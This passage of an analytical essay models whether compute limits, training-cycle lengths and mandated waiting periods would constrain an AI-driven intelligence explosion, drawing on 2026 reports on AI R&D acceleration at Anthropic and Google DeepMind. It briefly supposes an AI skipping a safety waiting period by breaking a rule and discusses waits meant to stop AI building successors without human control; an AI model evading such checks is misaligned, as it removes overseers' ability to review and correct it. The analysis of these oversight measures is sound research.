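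Forethought also estimates ρ by considering how much unlimited superhuman researchers could speed up software progress. It finds a ceiling below tenfold implausible and one below thirtyfold somewhat implausible, because these researchers could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and improve every part of the software. A ceiling of thirtyfold or more means that ρ is at least −0.2, so Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0.

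This last step depends heavily on judgement, because it converts a belief about how fast research could go into a value of ρ. The formula makes that belief more precise but adds no evidence for it. A sceptic who thinks experiments are hard to shrink could just as consistently accept a ceiling of 5. Forethought itself says this option deserves exploring.

Within its preferred range of ρ, Forethought expects compute to have little effect early in an explosion and a large one later. The table of ceilings only partly supports this. With ten times as much labour, progress is nearly as fast at ρ = −0.2 (2.8 times the original rate) as at ρ = 0 (3.2 times). With 1,000 times as much, it is 10 times the original rate at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times at ρ = 0. Automation could supply a thousandfold increase at once, so this difference might matter from the start.

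Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. It counts only a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year, without more hardware, as an explosion. At the recent pace of algorithmic progress, three- to sixfold a year, that increase would take about six to ten years. A milder acceleration, such as three years of progress in one, would be considerably more likely.

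### Whether labour and compute are balanced today

A weight of 0.5 means that 1% more compute and 1% more labour would speed up research equally. All the ceilings above assume this balance, which is very unlikely to hold exactly. Computing power for AI research has grown far faster than the number of researchers.

In a lab with all of OpenAI's chips but only one researcher, who thinks slowly, labour would be the scarce input, so nearly all the weight in the formula should go on labour. A weight of 0.5, with ρ at −0.4, would imply that no number of brilliant colleagues could make the lab more than 5.7 times as fast. That is wrong, because OpenAI's actual staff are clearly much more than 5.7 times as productive as one slow person.

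The ceilings are very sensitive to this choice.

| Weight on compute | Ceiling at ρ = −1 | Ceiling at ρ = −0.5 | Ceiling at ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 4 | 16 | 1,024 |
| One half | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| Two-thirds | 1.5 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Three-quarters | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.2 |

Labs' behaviour gives some idea of the right weight. They pay very high salaries for the best researchers, who keep asking for more chips, so both inputs must still be valuable. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, if a company divides its money efficiently, an input's share of spending equals its weight. Compute's share is about two-thirds, so Forethought's assumption of one half may be too generous. At ρ = −0.2, raising compute's weight from one half to two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to less than 8. But a company growing this fast may not divide its money efficiently, in which case its spending reflects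 only what its managers believe the weight to be.

Companies have been spending a growing share of their budgets on chips, which is evidence against a low ρ. If labour and compute were hard to substitute for each other, the enormous growth in compute should by now have made researchers the bottleneck, and the share spent on chips should have fallen as they got cheaper. The frontier version of the formula avoids this objection, because the number of frontier-sized experiments hasn't grown nearly as much as compute.

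A different thought experiment counts against any low ceiling on how much faster thinking can speed up progress. A lab whose staff all thought ten times more slowly than OpenAI's would surely progress much more slowly. If so, it would be odd if thinking faster stopped helping at exactly the speed of human researchers. The sceptic can answer that the slow lab would have more chips than it could use, while today's researchers already wait for chips. This answer is consistent, but it implies that extra chips would be almost worthless to the slow lab, which is hard to believe because even slow researchers could use them to try many designs automatically.

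### Estimates from 2026

Newer work hasn't settled the value of ρ. Tadepalli models a software intelligence explosion that requires AI both to take over more research tasks and to do them with less and less compute. The calibration uses an elasticity of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. Tadepalli drew the calibration's six inputs at random 200,000 times and got an explosion in 49% of cases, but warns against reading that figure as a probability.

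The elasticity in this model describes how well one research task can replace another. Compute means the chips that run the AI researchers, and Tadepalli explicitly leaves out the chips that run experiments. Knowing the elasticity exactly would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about the outcome, but that result has little bearing on the dispute over experiments. If the model added a shortage of experiments to its other limits, explosions would presumably occur less than 49% of the time.

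*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) ties progress more closely to compute. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. In the paper's theoretical model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons. The paper tests one prediction on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and finds that time horizons rise with training compute in the same way in both. This is evidence about training larger models, but it doesn't show how much a million AI researchers could discover with the chips they already had.

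Cunningham and colleagues propose getting the missing evidence from the labs. Ideally, a lab would give its teams random amounts of labour and compute and measure how much each team achieved. This experiment would be expensive with human staff but cheaper with AI labour. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

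The survey could detect only extreme cases. Managers would notice if doubling the number of researchers achieved almost nothing, as Whitfill and Wu's frontier version implies. But with a weight of 0.5, doubling the number makes progress 1.33 times as fast at ρ = −1, 1.40 times at ρ = −0.2 and 1.41 times at ρ = 0. No manager could tell the last two apart, even though adding researchers can never speed up progress more than 32 times at ρ = −0.2 and has no such limit at ρ = 0. A lab could distinguish these cases only by increasing labour a hundredfold or more, which is possible only with AI.

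Labs may already be running an uncontrolled version of this experiment. Cunningham and colleagues note OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The company evidently found it worthwhile to use chips for thinking when it could have used them for experiments. But it didn't publish the starting share, so the share could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. Only the second increase would leave noticeably fewer chips for experiments.

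### Telling a shortage of chips from bad software

A researcher who waits three days for a GPU can't easily tell whether the lab has too few GPUs or wastes the ones it has. In the formula, both reduce K. The useful computation available for experiments is

K = N × u

where N is the number of chips and u is their utilisation. If ρ is below zero, the ceiling on the speed of research is proportional to K. A lab that doubled its utilisation would therefore double its ceiling, just as if it had bought twice as many chips.

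Infrastructure thus matters most when compute is the real limit. If a lab has a ceiling of 4 and a utilisation of 20%, perfect software would raise the ceiling to 20. Software could not raise it further, but the lab could in principle keep adding chips.

There may be more room to improve chip utilisation in experiments than in final training runs, which engineers tune most carefully. Denain and Wu note that experiments leave chips idle between runs, crash more often and need more debugging. They assume a utilisation of roughly 15–35% for most of the final training. If experiments achieve only 10%, better software could in theory allow ten times as many experiments on the same chips. No lab has published its utilisation for experiments, which would be strong evidence of how much infrastructure matters.

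Buying more chips is a poor way to tell whether a lab is short of chips or has wasteful software, because extra chips usually help in both cases. A lab with wasteful software gets more useful computation from a larger cluster even if it wastes the same fraction. The result is more informative when extra chips don't help. If a job runs no faster, or even slower, as in the mathematics training that took longer on 128 GPUs than on 32, the lab's problem isn't simply a shortage of chips.

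Checking how busy the GPUs are while researchers wait is a more useful way to find out what is slowing a lab. If jobs are queuing while many GPUs sit idle, the problem is the scheduling software or the way the work is divided. If the GPUs are busy with useful work and the queue is still long, the lab needs more GPUs. If GPUs are idle because nobody has submitted an experiment worth running, the lab is short of ideas.

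Poor coordination can hold research back even when each job runs efficiently. Epoch AI suggests that a lack of inputs such as researchers and compute has usually limited research more than a lack of ways to coordinate them. Automation could change this by making labour abundant very quickly. Better agent teams would then let one project make good use of more compute at once, so a lab might not need more chips until it had improved its software.

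The most direct test is to improve the software while keeping the chips fixed, then see whether research speeds up. If it does after the number of completed experiments doubles, infrastructure was holding it back. If research hardly speeds up despite the extra experiments, something else was limiting it. If a lab raised its utilisation from 20% to 80% and still had a long queue of promising experiments, perfect software could provide only a quarter more computation, so any larger increase would have to come from new chips.

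## How long one round of improvement takes

Even a lab with plenty of chips has to do some of its research one step at a time. If an AI system discovers a better way to train its successor, the discovery can't speed up research until the lab has trained and tested that successor.

This points to a more defensible form of the infrastructure claim. Human-built processes may set a minimum cycle time, the time an improvement takes to go round the development loop once, though they may not limit how much AI improves on each pass. This version only requires the loop to contain a step that nobody can shorten below some limit. It can be true even if tools don't take up most of an agent's time and AI is good at rewriting software.

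### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter rounds

Jones's equation treats progress as continuous, so research gets slightly faster as soon as AI gets slightly better. Ord points out that real improvements arrive in rounds, and compares them to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. The sound has to travel back to the microphone before it can get louder again. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises about every tenth of a second. That delay is short enough to ignore, but a round of AI development can last for months.

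Let Aₙ be the ability of an AI system after n rounds, and let f(A) be the gain that a system of ability A achieves in one round. Then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Suppose f(A) is A² and A starts at 1. After the first round A is 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and after the fifth it is over 3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite after any number of rounds. If a round takes six months, A in the continuous equation starts growing at the same speed but reaches infinity after six months, when the step-by-step version has only reached 2.

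Rounds could also get shorter as AI improves. Let Tₙ be the length of round n (Ord's term is generation time) and ΔAₙ the gain it brings. Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite

The lengths of all the rounds must add up to a finite time, and the gains must add up without limit. Unusually large gains can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly.

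The table shows how long a lab needs for a given number of rounds under three different assumptions.

| Rounds completed | Each round half as long as the last, starting at 6 months | Round n takes 1/n years | Halving from 6 months, but never below 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 years | 2.9 years | 1.5 years |
| 100 | 1.0 years | 5.2 years | 9.0 years |
| 1,000 | 1.0 years | 7.5 years | 84 years |
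| Unlimited | 1 year | never | never |

If each round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into a year, and A reaches infinity even if each round adds only 1. If round n takes 1/n years, the rounds also shrink towards zero, but too slowly for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time.

Ord shows how sharp this boundary is with two extreme cases. If round n takes 1/n years, A never reaches infinity at a finite date, even if every round multiplies it by 2^A. But if round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, A reaches infinity at a finite date, even if round n adds only 1/n to it.

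The boundary looks much less important once these cases have dates. If the first round takes one year, the loop that reaches infinity takes about a century to get there, while the loop that never reaches it, starting from A = 1, produces a 620-digit number in just over two years. An intelligence explosion only has to compress years of progress into months, so it doesn't require infinite growth.

### What a minimum cycle time does

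In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple intelligence explosion in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes only one, because the AI researchers now think twice as fast. The third takes six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings are unchanged and take 3.75 years. After that, speed doubles every three months. The minimum prevents infinite growth, but speed still grows 16-fold a year, compared with 1.4-fold before AI took over.

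Ord thinks something like this is plausible for AI as a whole. Growth would accelerate while AI shortened the rounds, settle into a faster exponential once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, and finally flatten as AI approached some limit on its abilities. Genewein and colleagues also expect frictions to bend the curve into an S-shape, but they consider it unknown at what point this would happen. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring as much progress every year as humans alone would make in a decade.

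Larger gains per round can also make up for longer rounds. If each round takes three months, a lab could make ten years of progress in one year if each of its four rounds brought two and a half years' worth. With two-week rounds, each would need to bring about 4.6 months' worth. A minimum round length therefore makes an intelligence explosion harder, but prevents one only if the gains per round are too small to make up for it.

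### From seconds to decades

AI development contains many loops of different lengths. Ord estimates that redesigning a scaffold takes seconds, designing a better pretraining process takes months, and developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography takes decades. (Extreme ultraviolet lithography prints the finest patterns on today's chips. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text.)

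Seconds is an optimistic estimate for one round of scaffold improvement, because an agent has to test each change as well as write it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrote its own scaffold, took about two weeks to complete 80 rounds, or roughly four hours per round, presumably spent mostly on coding tests. An agent that skipped the tests could finish each round much faster, but it would often make itself worse.

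Ord expects other very short loops to run out of gains, as scaffold redesign does, because each changes only a small part of what makes AI good at research. If an agent doubles the usefulness of every new model by redesigning its scaffold, the percentage improvement from one model to the next is unchanged.

The short loops would add to that growth only if each new model could find larger improvements than the last. Otherwise, the slower loops would set the long-run pace. If pretraining then stopped producing gains too, progress would depend on hardware, which has an even longer cycle.

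### How the cycle time limits amplification

Burtsev's model, the source of the condition χ × r > 1, also takes cycle time into account. In its general form, gains build on each other when a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease, is above 1. The formula for it is

R = χa/σ

As before, χ is the share of each gain that survives the development pipeline. The feedback strength, a, is how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, and σ is how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

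R doesn't depend on τ, the time between an improvement and its effect on research, but τ limits how fast amplification can go. Suppose R is 1.5 and a lab makes a discovery that puts its AI 1% ahead of where it would have been. If research itself takes almost no time, the lead grows to about 1.5% after one cycle and 2.25% after two. The lead grows by a factor of R in each period of length τ, so its growth rate is ln R/τ and its doubling time is

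τ × ln 2 / ln R

If R is 1.5, the lead doubles about every ten months when τ is six months, and about every 1.7 months when τ is one month.

Both figures assume unlimited research speed. Burtsev's full equation also covers slower research, where cycle time matters less. The next table applies it to a lab whose software efficiency triples every year at the recent pace, with a β of 1 in Jones's equation.

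| Speed of research | Doubling time of a lead, τ = 6 months | Doubling time of a lead, τ = 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | 27 months | 17 months |
| Ten times the recent pace | 12 months | 3.4 months |
| Unlimited | 10.3 months | 1.7 months |

Shortening the cycle from six months to one month reduces the doubling time by only about a third at the recent pace, but by almost three-quarters at ten times that pace. A long cycle is therefore a fairly minor problem today, but it would become a serious one during an intelligence explosion, after AI had removed many of the other delays.

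These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured R for an AI lab and Burtsev chose six months only as a plausible cycle time. The paper's four main scenarios are also illustrative. They model the transition from AGI (roughly human-level general AI) to superintelligence, and they all use a six-month τ and differ only in the strength of the feedback, a. The transition takes about 53 years with the weakest feedback and less than six months, or less than one cycle, with the strongest.

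That is possible because improvements in the model arrive continuously. Those that AI makes before it reaches AGI keep arriving during the transition and speed up research. So even in a model with a fixed six-month delay, the explosion isn't necessarily slow. However, the strongest feedback is 30 times the weakest, and Burtsev acknowledges that no direct evidence constrains these values.

### Whether training runs set the minimum

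A training run that lasts three months or more is the most obvious long step in a software intelligence explosion. Imperfect software accounts for part of that time. At 40% utilisation, a 90-day run does 36 days' worth of computation at the chips' full speed, so perfect software could save at most 54 days. The other 36 days are due to the amount of computation, not human design, if the lab keeps the same chips, model and training method.

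But a lab can use better algorithms to shorten the training run instead of improving the model. If algorithms become 16 times as efficient, it could use a factor of four to cut a 12-week run to three weeks and the other factor of four to train a better model. Each new model would then improve by less than it could have.

Faster algorithmic progress also makes long training runs less attractive. Suppose a lab wants the best model it can get in three months. It can start training today, or spend two months improving its algorithms and train for only one. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the long run gets about 2.5 times as much effective compute as the short one. If they become three times as efficient each month, the short run uses algorithms that are nine times as efficient, so it gets three times as much effective compute as the long one in a third of the training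 time. Labs choose months-long runs partly because algorithms improve slowly enough to make them worthwhile.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) includes a version of its model in which labs have to retrain AI from scratch and use some of their software gains to speed up the training runs. It reaches the same broad conclusion as the main model, which gives about a 60% chance that AI would compress at least three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance for ten years. These probabilities depend heavily on guesswork, and the model assumes that people never pause to review a system or test its safety. Still, the need to retrain seems more likely to slow an intelligence explosion than to prevent one.

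A lab can also avoid most of the wait by training an existing model further. After pretraining, a model goes through post-training, in which it practises tasks and learns from the results, and the lab can repeat this stage without pretraining a new model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) discuss a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to limit how well newly pretrained models may predict text. They find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could most likely build even smarter AI despite the limit.

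If they are right, pretraining doesn't set the minimum cycle time for the early part of an explosion. But they admit that nobody knows how much further post-training can go without better pretrained models. Like scaffold redesign, post-training may run out of gains and leave the lab waiting for the next large pretraining run.

Published cycle times would help to settle this. Ord suggests requiring frontier labs to report them, especially for pretraining and for post-training by reinforcement learning. If a lab's pretraining cycle stayed at six months while its post-training cycle fell from two months to two weeks, its progress would be shifting to post-training. It would then matter whether the gains from post-training were shrinking.

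### Chips and data centres

Hardware loops are much harder to shorten. AI can help design a better chip, but a manufacturer still has to make it, and a company has to install it in a data centre with enough power. Making a fundamentally better chip may require better manufacturing equipment, which takes years to design and build.

Some of this time goes to human procedures, such as permits and contracts, and AI could make the design work much faster. But materials have to go through physical processes, and workers have to build factories and test machines. Some steps also have to happen in order, because a manufacturer has to make a chip before testing it and test it before mass-producing it. More intelligence could reduce the number of failed attempts, but somebody would still have to carry out the successful one.

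Larger projects can also lengthen the cycle. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that each tenfold increase in compute adds to the time between starting a project and putting it to use. Investors who face uncertain returns will also prefer to build in stages, checking how well each system sells before they pay for the next. Solomonoff's explosion, by contrast, requires each generation of hardware to arrive sooner than the last.

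These delays don't directly affect a software intelligence explosion, because it runs on existing chips. They would matter once software gains ran out, or if experiments needed more compute than the lab had. Physical construction would then limit progress, as in the rival view that compute sets the pace.

### Anthropic's waiting period and training delay

Anthropic recently chose to add a minimum delay to its development loop. Its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving future AI. Amodei also proposes a legal waiting period for all frontier companies, initially 60 to 90 days, to stop AI from building its own successors without human control.

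The company separately delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which models the path to superhuman AI, expect a six-week delay to matter less than a 14-day one. Lifland (2026) gives the results of the group's model in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, by Gould and Bostock (2026), uses the group's takeoff model to estimate how long the waiting period would delay superintelligence.

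| Measure | Milestone | Median or modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait throughout an explosion | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| The same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| The same | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait throughout | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
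| The same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait throughout | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The pretraining delay has so little effect because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, with staff and existing models still running experiments, improving post-training and developing better algorithms. When pretraining starts, Anthropic can use what they discovered in the meantime, so the resulting model should be somewhat better than the one it would have trained in November. Losing two to three days over six weeks is equivalent to doing research about 6% more slowly during that time. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer than the model's estimate.

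Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with the forecast because a six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead over a rival even if it hardly changes when AI reaches dangerous capabilities.

A waiting period causes more delay because it applies again to every new model. Gould and Bostock find that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by more than twice its length. But even 60-day waits delay it by only about four months in total, because researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait, and it is only slightly worse than the new one.

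The waits would slow research much more if each new model were far better than the last, because each wait would delay a larger improvement. Lifland's estimates for the 60- to 90-day wait also assume that it applies to every incremental improvement from January 2027. A company that could exempt small upgrades would lose less time.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls a 14-day wait wholly inadequate and imagines an explosion that takes six more generations of Claude. Even if research stopped during every wait, six waits would add only 12 weeks. Six 90-day waits would add almost 18 months, so a required wait could become a serious limit if it were long enough and actually stopped research.

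Neither measure comes close to the effect of a large cut in compute. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a company with a tenth of the compute for research and development would take about six times as long to go through an intelligence explosion, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. A chip shortage affects experiments, AI researchers and training runs at once, whereas a delay in pretraining leaves most of the improvement loop running.

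### How much of a round people could remove

A slow, human-designed step sets the minimum time for a round of improvement only when the important work can't proceed without it. The training delay illustrates why we can't simply add the length of such a step to the date of an intelligence explosion. If researchers can continue with an older model, use a different form of training or save their discoveries for the next run, a six-week delay may set them back only a few days.

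Suppose a round consists of a 12-week training run at 40% utilisation followed by a 14-day waiting period. The next table shows how the length of the round changes if the lab first perfects its training software, then makes its algorithms ten times as efficient and uses the whole gain to shorten the run.

| | Today | Perfect software | Perfect software and 10× better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
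| Training run | 84 days | 34 days | 3 days |
| Waiting period | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Whole round | 98 days | 48 days | 17 days |
| Waiting period's share | 14% | 29% | 81% |

Poor software accounts for 50 of the original 98 days, and AI is already good at removing that kind of waste. The remaining training time is computation, which better algorithms or more chips can shorten. Almost all the time left at the end is the waiting period. People designed it, but better lab tools won't shorten it, and an AI could skip it only by breaking a rule. Human review of AI's work is in the same category when a lab requires it for safety.

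Safety testing also accounts for some of the waiting period. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, by annawang (2026), proposes that a lab register each version of a model with an auditor and use it only for safety testing for a fixed period, starting at ten days and possibly rising to 90. The lab could keep training the model during that time. A ban on training would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing and would let unused algorithmic progress build up.

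annawang thinks the period may have to get longer as models improve, because some problems appear only during very long tasks, in models with memory or in large groups of agents. Faster computers would shorten some of these tests. But if a model has to work on a real project for a month before a fault appears, testers can't find the fault in a week unless they can simulate the project. The cycle time could then rise even as every training run got faster.

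## What AI companies' own figures show

The limits above all operate together inside a few companies, several of which now publish figures on how AI is changing their research. The figures conflict on whether progress has sped up. Outside evaluators concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, while Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. AI writes most of the code at both companies, so the amount of AI-written code can't by itself explain the difference.

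### Code and delegation at Anthropic

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that the share had passed 90% by November. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

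Some of the extra code is code that nobody would otherwise have written. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. This is another case of AI repairing infrastructure, but it didn't free four years of an engineer's time for research, because Anthropic would never have had someone spend that long on those errors.

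Anthropic also estimates how much of its research and development Claude "leads", a term from a six-level scale that Epoch AI designed, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. In more than 90% of the work, it at least did large chunks under close direction, but it did none of the work with full autonomy.

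*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks drawn from July's work logs, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff had done each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. This means an Anthropic model graded Anthropic's models. The sample also probably missed any thinking that nobody wrote down. The rise from 1% to 26% is too large for these problems to explain easily, but it only measures who does the work and doesn't measure how fast the work gets done.

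### How much faster AI makes people

Uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' output or speed. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was an uplift of about four times. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, since many employees may not have considered the question carefully and developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

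METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

METR's own measurements are far lower. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) presents new data on software developers, whose uplift METR put at 1.04 to 1.2 times. The AI Futures Project's estimate for coding is in between, at about 2 times.

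These estimates don't necessarily contradict each other. METR's data predate the release of Mythos Preview, and the developers it studied may work differently from the staff of an AI lab. Output can also increase without each task getting faster, since a researcher with five agents working at once may wait just as long for each result but get five results instead of one. Still, a measured factor of 1.2 deserves more confidence than a guessed factor of 4. A lab could measure its own uplift by giving staff AI for some tasks and not for others.

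### From more code to more research

More code speeds up AI progress only if it leads to more research and that research leads to better models. Some of the gain can disappear at each step.

Code output at Anthropic rose eightfold. A commenter on an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher, points out that if coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code, then even instant coding could only double both research and code output. At least one of those assumptions must therefore be wrong. Either coding used to take at least seven-eighths of researchers' time, or they now use much more code for each piece of research.

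The second explanation is more plausible, because people use more of something when it takes less effort to produce. They might build a tool to inspect results that they would once have checked by eye. The two-input formula from the discussion of compute can describe this, with code and all other research work as the inputs. The next table shows how much research output would have risen if code output rose eightfold and researchers divided their time as productively as possible.

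| Coding's share of time before AI | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.6× | 1.7× | 1.7× |
| One half | 2.7× | 2.8× | 2.9× |
| Three-quarters | 4.8× | 4.8× | 5.0× |

The results here depend heavily on coding's original share of the work and very little on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 1, research output is multiplied by 8 raised to the power of that share, so the staff's estimate of four times the output would fit if coding had taken about two-thirds of their time. All the figures are probably too high, because they are based on the assumption that the new code is as useful as the old, which Anthropic itself doubts.

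Poor choices about what to build can cancel out the rest of the gain. In the same discussion, one person describes testing more product ideas more quickly but finding good ones about as often as before. Anthropic says its staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

AI could help choose what to try next, and Anthropic has tested this on past research sessions. It picked 129 moments at which a researcher had chosen a wrong direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But at 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common,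 following Mythos Preview throughout would have improved on the researcher's choice in roughly 42% of cases, so it was still worth waiting for a person to decide.

### From more research to faster progress

Even a real increase in research output may do little for AI progress if experiments are scarce. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that people would have to work about 5 times faster to double the pace of progress, and interprets the AI Futures Project's model as implying about 8 times. Anthropic wrote that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Redwood Research interprets this as about 40 times and considers it far too pessimistic.

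The table applies these three views to the uplift estimates above. It assumes that each 1% increase in working speed always adds the same percentage to progress.

| Speed of work needed to double progress | Progress at an uplift of 1.2 | At 2 | At 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× (Redwood Research) | 1.08× | 1.35× | 1.8× |
| 8× (AI Futures Project's model) | 1.06× | 1.26× | 1.6× |
| 40× (Anthropic) | 1.03× | 1.14× | 1.3× |

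An uplift of 4 could mean that progress is almost twice as fast or only 30% faster. The extra research that doesn't show up as progress could be waiting for chips or a long training run, or its results could fail to carry over to larger models.

Anthropic asked teams of Claude agents to find out how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weaker model's performance and the stronger model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, although people chose the problem and the scoring. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the fourfold better score on the research problem did much less for Anthropic's products.

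### Acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence on the final step comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

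METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

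Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models' scores alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no change in the underlying rate. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend.

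METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. That would mean AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. By Redwood Research's conversion, people would have to work about 3.4 times as fast to produce that increase, which is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. By Anthropic's conversion, they would have to work about 17 times as fast, which nobody claims. So if METR is right, either Anthropic underestimated how much progress speeds up when people work faster, or AI helps in ways that don't show up as faster human work.

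Anthropic's own estimate had been close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version says that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research. The private version gives a central estimate just below a doubling and says the true figure was plausibly higher. The difference matters because Anthropic has promised to treat a doubling due to AI as a safety threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted assessment.

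In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. Anthropic's engineers still use human-designed tools, training software and the Transformer, so these evidently allowed a large speed-up. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the individual bottlenecks and most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it did so to protect information that could help other AI developers.

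### A steady pace at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported very different figures, which Decrypt covered in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to extra compute and organisational investment. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

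People still steer 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes, while Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's work. These percentages measure different things, so they don't show which company has delegated more, or that Google DeepMind has seen no acceleration. People also supervise and correct the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic reports no fully autonomous work. If Anthropic counted every change that a person steered, its figure might be as high as Google DeepMind's, or higher.

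AI could also be contributing to progress even if the index is steady. If an uplift of 2 speeds up progress by only 14–35%, as in the table above, the speedup could easily be too small to see in benchmark scores. And if ideas are getting harder to find, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep the same pace.

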